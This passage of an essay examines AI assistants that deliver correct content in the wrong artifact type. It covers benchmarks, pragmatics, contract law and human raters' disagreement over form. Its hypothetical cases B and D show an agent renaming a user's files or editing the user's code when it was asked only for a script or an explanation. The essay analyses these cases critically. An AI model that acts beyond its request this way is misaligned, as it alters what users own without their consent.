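# When an AI Model Delivers the Right Substance in the Wrong Artifact Type

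## Substance, artifact type and evident purpose

AI assistants carry out requests made in ordinary language, using large language models that have learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Early assistants could only reply in a chat window. Current ones can also save spreadsheets and slide decks, write and run code, change files on a user's computer and pass data directly to other programs. An assistant asked for a household budget can therefore present the same figures in a paragraph, a table in the chat, an Excel file, a PDF or a small web page. It can get every figure right and still choose the wrong artifact type.

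The substance of an output is its content, such as facts, figures, reasoning or code, which can be right or wrong whatever its form. The artifact type is that form, such as a chat reply, a spreadsheet file, a script (a short program that does a chore), a code change, a plan or a bare data object. The evident purpose is what a reasonable reader who knows the context of the request would think the requester wants the output for.

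Researchers who test language models have separated content from form for some time. *FoFo* (Xia, Xing and colleagues, 2024) divides instruction-following into content-following and format-following, and tests only the latter. One of its tasks calls for a prescription for a 55-year-old with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. The task specifies the sections and the layout, with medications in a table, lifestyle advice in bullet points and patient details aligned left. An answer that misses one format requirement fails, even if its medical content is sound.

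Substance and artifact type are harder to separate in spreadsheets. A sheet with live formulas contains a calculation that a table of the same numbers lacks, and whether that calculation is part of the substance depends on the job. *Harness^2* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically revises the tools and instructions around a model. The system instructs the model that picks the final output to count a requested number as not delivered if a formula appears in its place. But a finance team that plans to change the inputs would want the formula.

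### How artifact type differs from style

Style covers tone, length, headings and bullet points. If the bullets are removed from a chat reply, the user still reads it in the same place. Changing the artifact type changes what the user can do next. The user can recalculate a spreadsheet or rerun a script next month, but has to copy a table out of the chat before working with it.

As a rough test, an output is the wrong artifact type if the recipient would have to convert it before using it, not if they would just find it less pleasant to read. Conversion loss is the share of an output's value lost because it came in the wrong type. This loss is close to zero when a user pastes six rows into Excel, and nearly total when a program rejects the output overnight with nobody there to fix it.

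*FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for business uses of language models. It separates word counts, paragraph counts and tone, which earlier benchmarks mostly tested, from output formats that software has to parse, where a violation causes failures downstream even if the answer is factually correct.

Whether formatting is only a matter of style depends on the recipient, though. Programmers mark off a block of code in a chat with a code fence, usually three backticks above and below, and the chat window shows the block in a box. The fence is a matter of style when the recipient is a person, but a program that accepts only data cannot load output that includes it. A code fence is one kind of wrapper, meaning text or markup around an otherwise correct answer. An introductory sentence is another.

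Artifact type doesn't always matter more than style, either. *DelegateEval* (2026), a design for testing agents that carry out jobs for clients, instead sorts requirements into necessary conditions and general preferences. Work that fails any necessary condition can't be accepted, while preferences go to a rubric, a written list of criteria. A length limit can be a necessary condition, for instance when an application form cuts off at 500 words. A user who only wants to print a letter may not care which word-processor format it comes in.

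### Reading the purpose off the request

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude AI models should behave, distinguishes several things a person wants from a request. Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Final goals are the objectives behind the request. A user who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. Background desiderata are standards the user might not think to state, such as staying in the same programming language.

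An artifact type can belong to any of these levels. The user may name it, the goal may imply it, or it may be a background expectation, as when someone uploads a Word document for corrections and assumes they will get a Word document back.

Evident purpose includes a user's final goals only as far as the request and its context show them. Anthropic cautions Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that understand intentions as well as instructions. But a passage in the new rules, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also warns against a model that "privately decides" the matter for the user.

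Some requests are underspecified, meaning they leave open a choice that matters to the result. For example, the wording of "Can you do a budget for the Lisbon trip?" fits a table in the chat about as well as it fits a file.

### Five cases

In the cases below, an agent is a model that works in steps with tools, such as a file system or a command line.

- (A) A user asks for a spreadsheet and gets the right table in the chat.
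- (B) A user asks for a script to rename files, and the agent renames them itself.
- (C) A program asks for bare JSON, a standard text format for data, and gets correct JSON inside a code fence.
- (D) A user asks how to fix a bug, and the agent edits the code.
- (E) A user asks for a PDF of a budget "so my team can edit the figures".

The first four outputs are correct in substance, but the requests differ in how much they reveal about purpose. In case A the only clue is the word "spreadsheet", which may mean that the user wants to sort and add things up, or may be a loose word for a table. In case B the agent has renamed the files, which is enough if the user had only one folder to tidy. But a script can be run again on the next folder, and the user can read it before any file changes. Case D is similar, but the request is vaguer, because "how do I fix this?" is sometimes a question and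 sometimes a polite way of asking the agent to do it. In both B and D the agent has also changed something the user owned, which a script or an explanation on its own would not have done.

Unlike Case C, Case E has a person receiving the artifact. That person has explicitly stated a purpose that conflicts with the artifact type, because a PDF preserves a fixed layout and is awkward to edit.

An assistant can go wrong by missing the named type while serving the purpose, as in case B if the renaming was a one-off. It can also deliver the named type but defeat the purpose, as when it answers case E with an ordinary PDF. If it sends an editable spreadsheet and no PDF, it misses the named type but doesn't defeat the purpose. Case C depends on the program. Some programs strip code fences before reading the data, so the output still serves its purpose. A strict program stops with an error, in which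 case the output fails on both type and purpose.

Similar cases occur on real benchmarks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working AI agents, describes a compliance checker built by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checker returned the policy it had applied, the violations it had found and a summary, as prose and JSON. It left out a required true-or-false field named "compliant", so all 50 samples in each of three trials failed the output contract, the agreed form that the receiving program relies on. *AppSci-Bench* notes that useful findings do not remove the defect. This failure closely resembles case C, except that a wrapper adds something to a complete answer, and here part of the answer was missing.

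A file of the right type that doesn't serve its purpose is harder to spot, because a file with the correct name is in the correct folder. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional design work, notes that the presence of a required resource in a print file does not establish that the file is suitable for printing or that a factory would accept it. For a task that calls for an editable presentation, *DelegateEval* lists the following evidence: the file opens, specified objects can be edited, and key figures are preserved. A deck made of screenshots would fail this check despite having the right file extension, because the objects in the screenshots could not be edited.

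Xu and colleagues treat the two problems separately in their instructions for choosing among finished outputs. The first check, delivery, is whether every named item is present at the requested path and in the requested form. The second, conformance, counts extra columns or renamed headers as deviations even when they look helpful. Checks on facts and internal consistency follow, and then operational fitness, which covers whether the output is the right kind of artifact and whether the intended person or system can use it without reconstructing missing work. Case A fails on delivery, while a plain PDF in case E passes that check but has problems with operational fitness.

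### Agents and harnesses

The harness is the software around an agent that supplies its tools, instructions and working loop. Xu and colleagues use the formula Agent = Model + Harness, and their harness has eight editable parts: a system prompt (standing instructions), guardrails, memory, skills, tool guidance, scripts, subagents and a plugin that acts while tools are running.

The harness limits which artifact types a model can produce. A model with no tool for saving files can only print a table, so case A then reflects the product more than the model. *DUET* (2026), a system in which a solving agent and a grading agent improve together, includes instructions for an agent that works in Excel workbooks. Under these instructions, required content must never exist only in the chat reply, which rules out case A. If the task calls for a Word or PDF document that Excel alone cannot make, the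 agent should deliberately deliver the wrong type, putting the complete text on a labelled sheet and briefly noting the limitation.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which runs the test tasks, records the steps and grades the results. It also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In case A, the transcript contains every figure the user wanted, but the outcome includes no file. A grader that reads only the transcript could easily give a different score from one that checks only the outcome.

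### Raters, graders and rubrics

Paying raters to score or compare outputs is expensive, so developers often collect a limited number of ratings and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give. The prediction is harder where raters disagree about form. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models of this kind apply broadly but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check.

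Automated graders score outputs without a person. Both code-based graders and model judges can mis-score an output's form. Code-based graders include answer parsers, which extract the answer from an output and compare it with a reference, and test suites, which run the code a model has written and check what it does. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives exact matching and unit tests (small checks on individual parts of a program) as the usual methods in mathematics and programming. A model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern, and model judges as flexible but variable from run to run and in need of calibration against people.

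A grader also has to know which artifact to look for. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project for running agent benchmarks at scale, has a procedure for labelling attempts in which the deliverable never appeared. The grader first works out the required artifact and its location from the task or the test code. It then looks for an explicit message that the file is missing. If there is none, it searches every tool call for evidence that the agent made the artifact. If the agent did make it, even badly, this label does not apply and a rubric about content applies instead. The task also has to state the requirement. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without giving a file path, although the tests looked for it at a particular path, so a competent agent could fail through no fault of its own.

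For open-ended work, raters and model judges often use a rubric. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The judge marks each criterion $k$ with $a_k = 1$ if the output satisfies it and $a_k = 0$ if it does not. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, and the score is the weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If a rubric for case A gives correct totals a weight of 3, complete categories a weight of 2 and "is a spreadsheet file" a weight of 1, the chat table scores 5/6, or about 0.83. If the weight on the file is 5 instead, the same table scores 0.5. Anthropic notes that scoring can also be binary, with every grader required to pass, in which case the table scores 0. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes ranking outputs first by the number of hard rules they satisfy and using graded principles only to break ties. The table's rank then depends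 largely on whether the rubric lists the file type as a hard rule or as a principle.

These choices affect rankings, because a benchmark that scores case C as zero ranks a model that returns correct data in a stray code fence no higher than one that gets the data wrong. They also affect how models behave. In reinforcement learning, a standard stage of training, a model receives a reward for each response and shifts toward the kind that earned more. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers have to decide what to reward as well as how much, and that they may reward style, consistency or length alongside correctness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* combines rubric-based, global and code-based scores into a single reward used for both evaluation and training. If such a reward gives the chat table in case A full marks, training does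 not push the model to make the file.

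## What an instruction asks for: linguistics, contract law and developers' published rules

Scoring an output for its artifact type requires deciding what the user asked for, which is rarely clear from the words alone. "Can you write a script to rename these files?" is literally a question about ability, but a user who got only "yes" in reply would be annoyed. Philosophers of language have explained how listeners infer a request from such a question. Their explanation also helps show where an assistant that goes beyond the words starts to guess.

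### From the words to the request

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation assume each speaker is contributing what the exchange needs at that point, given its shared purpose. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims: a contribution should be as informative as necessary and no more (quantity), true (quality), relevant (relation) and clear (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. In one of Grice's examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, though the passer-by mentioned neither.

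Grice meant the principle to cover practical help as well as talk. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A person baking a cake who needs a spoon doesn't expect a rubber trick spoon, and has no use for an oven cloth while still mixing the ingredients, although the cloth may be welcome later. These examples also apply to artifact types. A slide deck made of screenshots is like the rubber spoon, and an agent that edits the code while the user is still deciding what to do is like a helper who hands over the oven cloth too early.

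In *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975), John Searle reconstructed in ten steps how a listener works out that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request. The listener notices that the question is literally about ability and assumes that the speaker has some purpose in asking it. The speaker surely knows that the answer is yes, and nothing about the dinner suggests an interest in the ability for its own sake, so the question must have another purpose. A request makes sense only if the listener can carry it out, and people at dinner often want salt, so the speaker is probably asking for it. The same reasoning applies to the script. The user almost certainly knows that the assistant can write one, and the question would be pointless unless they wanted it written.

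In case B, this reasoning supports writing the script. Renaming the files requires a further inference, that the user wants the script in order to give the files new names and so the new names are what matters. That may be a good guess, but the wording of the request doesn't support it. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel what a remark merely suggests without contradicting what it states. The user in case B could have added "I want to read it before anything changes" without contradicting the request.

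In case D, the reasoning fails at an earlier step. Searle's listener looks for a hidden request because the literal question would be pointless. But someone who asks "how do I fix this bug?" usually doesn't know the answer, so the literal question has a point. Any reason to treat it as a request has to come from the setting. A programmer who types it into a code-editing tool may well want the edit, while a student who types it into a tutoring app probably doesn't.

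People often deal with this kind of doubt by responding to both meanings. For *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark had callers telephone local merchants with questions that could also be requests. When asked whether the shop closed before seven, a merchant could say just "no", or "no, we close at nine", which also tells the caller what they probably wanted to know. An assistant can do something similar in case D by explaining the fix and offering to apply it. Going ahead and applying it as well is different, because an unwanted edit may do harm and the merchant's extra information did not.

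Language models have been able to draw simple inferences of this kind for some years. Laura Ruis and colleagues, in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), asked models whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. For example, "I wore gloves" means no in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" People got about 86% right. Most models of the time did much worse, but GPT-4 roughly matched people when prompted to reason step by step. Each test question has one right answer, though, whereas a sensible person could read the requests in cases B and D either way.

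### The wrong pipe

Courts have long dealt with work that is sound but isn't what the contract specified. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), New York's highest court heard a dispute over a country house that had cost about $77,000 to build. The contract called for wrought-iron pipe made by one manufacturer, Reading. Through a subcontractor's oversight, much of the pipe came from other makers, and nobody noticed until the owner had lived there for months. By then the walls enclosed most of the plumbing, and replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the finished house. The builder declined to replace it, sued for the unpaid balance of about $3,500, and offered to show that the other brands were just as good.

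The builder won by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion is a standard statement of substantial performance, the doctrine that a builder whose work has a trivial and innocent defect is still owed the price, minus an allowance. The allowance is usually the cost of fixing the defect, but when that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, the owner gets only the difference in value, which here was nominal or nothing. Cardozo told courts to weigh "the purpose to be served, the desire to be gratified", the excuse for the deviation and the cruelty of enforcing the exact terms. The doctrine does not protect someone who deviates deliberately, and the parties can make exact performance a condition of payment if they say so clearly. The dissenting judges thought the owner was entitled to the pipe he had contracted for, whatever his reason for wanting it.

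Sales of goods follow a stricter rule, known as perfect tender. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, whose sales rules every US state except Louisiana has adopted, a buyer may reject goods that "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". English law was once just as strict. In *Arcos v. Ronaasen* (1933), the House of Lords let a buyer reject wooden staves because most of them were slightly thicker than the half inch ordered, although they would have made perfectly good cement barrels. (Parliament later restricted business buyers' right to reject goods over such slight defects.)

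The American code softens the rule by giving the seller a right to cure. If the buyer rejects the goods, the seller can give notice and deliver the right ones before the contract deadline. The seller may also get some time after the deadline if they had reasonable grounds to think the buyer would accept the first delivery.

Comparing these rules with an assistant's choice of artifact type is only an analogy. Some writers on AI draw on contracts, but for other purposes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares the goals that designers give AI systems with contracts, because both are incomplete. It argues that human contracts still work partly because courts and shared customs fill the gaps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, likens agreeing on an agent's tasks and limits to a consulting firm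 submitting a scope of work.

The analogy is useful mainly because it shows why houses and goods differ. A merchant can take back barrel staves and resell them, but a builder can't do that with pipe inside a wall. Case A is more like the staves, because the assistant can produce the spreadsheet in seconds and the user has little reason to settle for the table. Case B may be more like the pipe, because the old file names can be hard to restore if nobody recorded them. But Cardozo was lenient about an oversight, whereas the agent in case B renamed the files on purpose. A builder who had deliberately chosen the other pipe would have had a much weaker claim.

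In case C, a strict program is like a buyer with a perfect-tender contract, although the assistant may not get a chance to cure. Case E resembles another rule in the code, under which a seller implicitly promises that goods will be fit for the buyer's purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose them. According to the official commentary, a buyer who insists on a particular brand isn't relying on the seller in this way. Similarly, a user who insists on a PDF isn't relying on the assistant to notice the problem, but one who wrote "PDF" out of habit is.

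Substantial performance is also a rule about what happens after the work is finished. The builder had broken the contract, and the court was deciding how much the breach should cost. Cardozo did not hold that builders may choose their own pipe. The doctrine is therefore more useful to a grader, who can give partial credit as a court reduces the price, than to an assistant that hasn't started yet.

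### How people judge the letter and the spirit of a rule

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. H. L. A. Hart thought the text of such a rule is enough to settle the clear cases. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it would not disturb the peace and quiet the rule is meant to protect.

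Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on this argument. They describe acts that break a rule's text, its purpose, both or neither, and ask people whether each act broke the rule. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), by Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme de Almeida, found that both text and purpose influenced the answers, with text having the larger effect. People gave more weight to purpose when conditions encouraged a quick judgment and more weight to text when conditions encouraged them to think it over.

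For *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen and colleagues ran a survey experiment in 15 countries and several related studies, with 5,794 participants in all. People mostly followed the letter of the rule, though how closely varied a lot between countries, and legal experts followed it more closely than the public did. In a further experiment, pairs of participants who could not communicate had an incentive to give the same answer, which pushed them further toward the literal meaning. The researchers' explanation is that people who might disagree about a rule's purpose can still expect one another to read its words the same way.

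People seem to answer differently when asked about blame. In *The Letter Versus the Spirit of the Law* (2014), Stephen Garcia, Patricia Chen and Matthew Gordon found that violating the spirit of a law affected how culpable people thought someone was, beyond any effect of violating its letter. A rater asked whether case A met the request may therefore judge it more harshly than one asked how bad the answer was.

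All of these studies are about public rules, which have to work for strangers. A request to an assistant has one author, who might be delighted with something slightly different. I would be wrong to expect the preference for the letter to carry over in full to users. -->

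## Why human raters disagree about form

A rater is rarely the person who made the request. In case A, the user asked for a spreadsheet and got a table in the chat. A rater doesn't know whether that user planned to sort the figures or only glance at them, so two sensible raters can guess differently. Developers use such ratings to train reward models and check model judges, so how they handle disagreements affects what an assistant learns to deliver.

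*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied why raters disagree, using two existing collections of rated chat replies, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could call a tie or prefer one reply slightly or significantly. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair scored each reply separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

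### How often raters split, and over what

The researchers called a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which reply was better, unless every rater either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had raters who significantly preferred it.

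Overall agreement was low. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Zhang and colleagues used a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and got 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the rates add up to more than 100%.

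| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification: each reply fits a valid reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: how to use paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
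| Refusal over what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

These samples have only 50 to 100 pairs, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of roughly eight to eleven points, and the difference between the two datasets on format may be due to chance. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on what caused the disagreements (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58).

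"Format" in this table means the layout of a chat reply. In one example, a user asks how two Chinese cities' styles of hot pot differ. One reply is a numbered list of differences, and the other has a heading for each city. This is a difference of style, because the user reads either reply in the same window and has nothing to convert. The format rates are therefore only indirect evidence about artifact type. Raters might agree more about a missing file than about a heading when the request names the file, and less when it doesn't.

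Task underspecification is closer to the subject. Its example is the one-line prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that people often use by typing commands at a prompt that reads "postgres=#". The first reply describes the server in the first person, as robust and scalable. The second reply is an agreement to pretend, followed by "postgres=#" in a code block and the question "Now what?"

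Someone who wants to practise database commands without installing anything needs the second reply, because they can start typing under it, while someone who wants a short speech for a class in which each pupil plays a piece of software needs the first. The word "pretend" seems to favour acting over describing. A database programmer would probably recognise the second reply as a command prompt at once, but a rater who has never seen one might think the reply is unfinished. This choice resembles the one in case D between explaining a fix and making it, except that here a user who gets the wrong reply only has to send one more message.

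### What a reward model does with a split

The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward model is the Bradley-Terry method. The model gives each output a single number, its reward $r$, and the difference between two rewards determines the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If a share $q$ of raters prefers A, and the model predicts a probability $p$, the quantity that training reduces is

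$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Suppose four raters compare a spreadsheet file with a chat table. If they split two against two, the ideal gap between the rewards is zero. If three prefer the file, the ideal probability is 0.75 and the gap is about 1.1. If all four prefer it, there is no ideal gap, and training keeps pushing the rewards apart until it stops.

In principle, the method can represent a split among raters. But developers commonly take a majority vote first, so a three-to-one vote for the file gives the model the same training signal as a unanimous one.

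Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority votes and, separately, on every rating. On MultiPref pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave its preferred reply an average probability of 0.79. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, it still gave its preferred reply 0.66. Training on every rating lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58.

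The pattern is clearer in another common kind of reward model, which predicts the 1-to-5 score directly. In a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for the sharply split ones. The gap was therefore almost as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

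The researchers also tested whether a small gap could predict that raters would disagree. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and training on every rating didn't help. Two larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400.

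An assistant trained with such a reward model would probably learn to give everyone the majority's choice, for example a chat table whenever someone mentions a budget. Zhang and colleagues did not train an assistant to check this.

### Predicting the spread as well as the average

Their alternative is to predict a range of opinions for each output. The reward becomes a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean $\mu$, for how good raters think the output is on average, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, for how much they differ. The difference between two outputs then has its own distribution:

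$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The term with $\rho$ accounts for raters giving similar outputs similar scores. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to its actual share among the raters' answers.

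Suppose a spreadsheet file has a mean reward 0.4 higher than a chat table, and $\rho$ is zero. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 for both, the model predicts that about 58% of raters will call it a tie and 40% will slightly prefer the file. If $\sigma$ is 1.2, it predicts that 26% will significantly prefer the file and 13% the table. A single-number reward model would treat these two cases identically.

The method raised AUROC on MultiPref to 0.615, from 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, and it was just as accurate at picking the reply that raters preferred. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, but was slightly less accurate. Both gains are about 0.16, which is a real improvement, but neither model is a reliable detector. Even a model scoring 0.648 ranks a diverging pair below an agreed one about a third of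 the time. A wide spread also doesn't show what the raters differ over, so a developer would still have to read the pair to learn whether they disagreed about the artifact type or the length.

Model judges were similarly decisive. A model judge using a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged, but in only 42.6% of the pairs they considered ties.

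The same study found that model judges mark down clarifying questions. On underspecified requests from a test set called CocoNot, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. In six of the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, a model had asked for clarification, and that reply lost in five. Six prompts is a very small sample, and the CocoNot figures are averages over groups of replies rather than matched pairs. Still, a judge like this would probably mark an assistant down for asking whether the Lisbon budget should be a file. The scoring also happens before the user can answer, so a question gets no credit for the better deliverable it might lead to.

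### Clearer guidelines and more context

Clearer instructions are the obvious way to reduce disagreement among raters, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this during data collection. About 1,000 raters scored replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team explained how its guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as scoring helpfulness when the request is unclear. A final round of filtering raised it to 0.791. Agreement on verbosity improved less, from 0.342 to 0.548.

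The guidelines explain only part of this agreement. The team also kept only the three closest ratings out of as many as five and removed raters who often disagreed with the rest. At the end it dropped pairs whose helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. In all, it excluded about half the ratings from the published dataset. Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 for HelpSteer2 after putting the disputed pairs back. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because theirs measures agreement on preferences between replies rather than on the scores themselves, but much of the published agreement clearly comes from excluding ratings that disagreed.

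For a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar filters and report a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying ratings and disputed pairs. Raters could also mark that neither reply was valid, but a single such vote removed the pair. If two models both paste a table into the chat when the user needed a file, and one rater rejects both replies for that reason, the pair is removed and a reward model never learns from it.

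Guidelines can also change the reasons raters give for their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told raters to focus on the substance of replies, then used a language model to classify their written reasons. Only 5.9% of these reasons mentioned style. This suggests the guidance worked, though raters may have left out reasons they knew it discouraged.

Another approach is to give raters the information that the request lacks. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write follow-up questions and answers for vague requests, on matters such as the user's expertise, the intended audience and the wanted format ("Do you want a step-by-step overview or just a summary?"). Three people judged each pair of replies. When the raters saw this context but the replying models did not, average agreement with the majority rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage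 points, depending on which models had written the replies, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models also saw the context before replying, agreement rose significantly in one comparison, from 66% to 75%.

Raters with context also cited surface features such as style and length less often. Without context, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, but when both raters and models had it, raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Gemini stayed ahead when only the raters had context, so the reversal seems to come mainly from the models' new replies. Knowing the user's purpose helped raters a little in this study and may have helped the models more.

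Whether agreement among raters is a good sign depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority over the outcome. Its main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Clear guidelines and high agreement are good signs if raters are there to apply a developer's rule about artifact types, but guidelines that settle the question in advance defeat the purpose if raters are there to show what users want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training and screen design also each shifted people's stated preferences in sequential decision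 tasks, although the underlying reward stayed the same.

### Scales, forced choices and separate ratings

The rating scale also affects how much raters agree. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that fine-grained ratings vary more than yes-or-no labels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and model judges agreed best on a 0-to-5 scale and worst on a 0-to-10 scale. Raters for *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual dataset, graded replies from A to D but had trouble separating A from B consistently. Merging the two grades gave steadier agreement.

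Comparing outputs seems to be easier than scoring them one at a time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested both methods with experts making aesthetic judgements. Each expert's ranking matched the group's more closely when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores from 1 to 5 (0.71 to 0.87). The experts used the scale very differently, with one giving a 1 or a 5 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. Raters may also have used the scale differently in HelpSteer3-Preference, where one contractor's raters mostly chose "better" and another's mostly chose "slightly better", though the second group also had different and perhaps easier prompts.

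However, a comparison can show that a file is better than a table without showing whether the table was good enough. A grader who has to accept or reject a deliverable needs to know that.

A yes-or-no question creates a different difficulty because it makes raters choose one answer even when both seem reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes among the effect of this forced choice, real differences in how raters interpret a task, and lapses of attention. Imagine 100 raters deciding whether the chat table in case A met the request. Thirty think the only reasonable answer is yes, 20 think it is no, and 50 could defend either. If 40 of those 50 choose yes, the table passes by 70 votes to 30. If a line in the guidelines leads 40 of them to choose no instead, it fails by 60 to 40, even though no rater's opinion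 of the table has changed.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In their test on ratings of toxic comments, the model judge selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected with their method. The test didn't include artifact types, but the same question format would suit rating those.

Raters could also score form and substance separately, an idea that goes back at least to *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023). Wu and Aji had people and models compare answers containing deliberate mistakes. Crowd workers rated a full-length answer with several minor factual errors above a short answer with none. When asked to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, GPT-4 became better at ranking answers by accuracy. The crowd workers did not improve noticeably, and a separate accuracy score helps little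 if raters don't check the facts.

HelpSteer2 also had separate scores, and those for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. Raters may have considered a correct reply helpful almost by definition. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), so raters can judge a feature of form separately from overall quality. A score for artifact type might correlate with helpfulness as strongly as correctness did or as weakly as verbosity did. In case A, some raters would probably lower the helpfulness score because the file was missing, and others would record the problem only under artifact type.

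In Multi-SFT, raters could flag a faulty instruction without lowering the reply's grade, and they had to name the kind of error for any grade below A, with "format error" among the options. For case E, where the user asks for a PDF that colleagues can edit, a rater could in principle flag the contradictory request and still grade the output fairly.

### Is it just carelessness?

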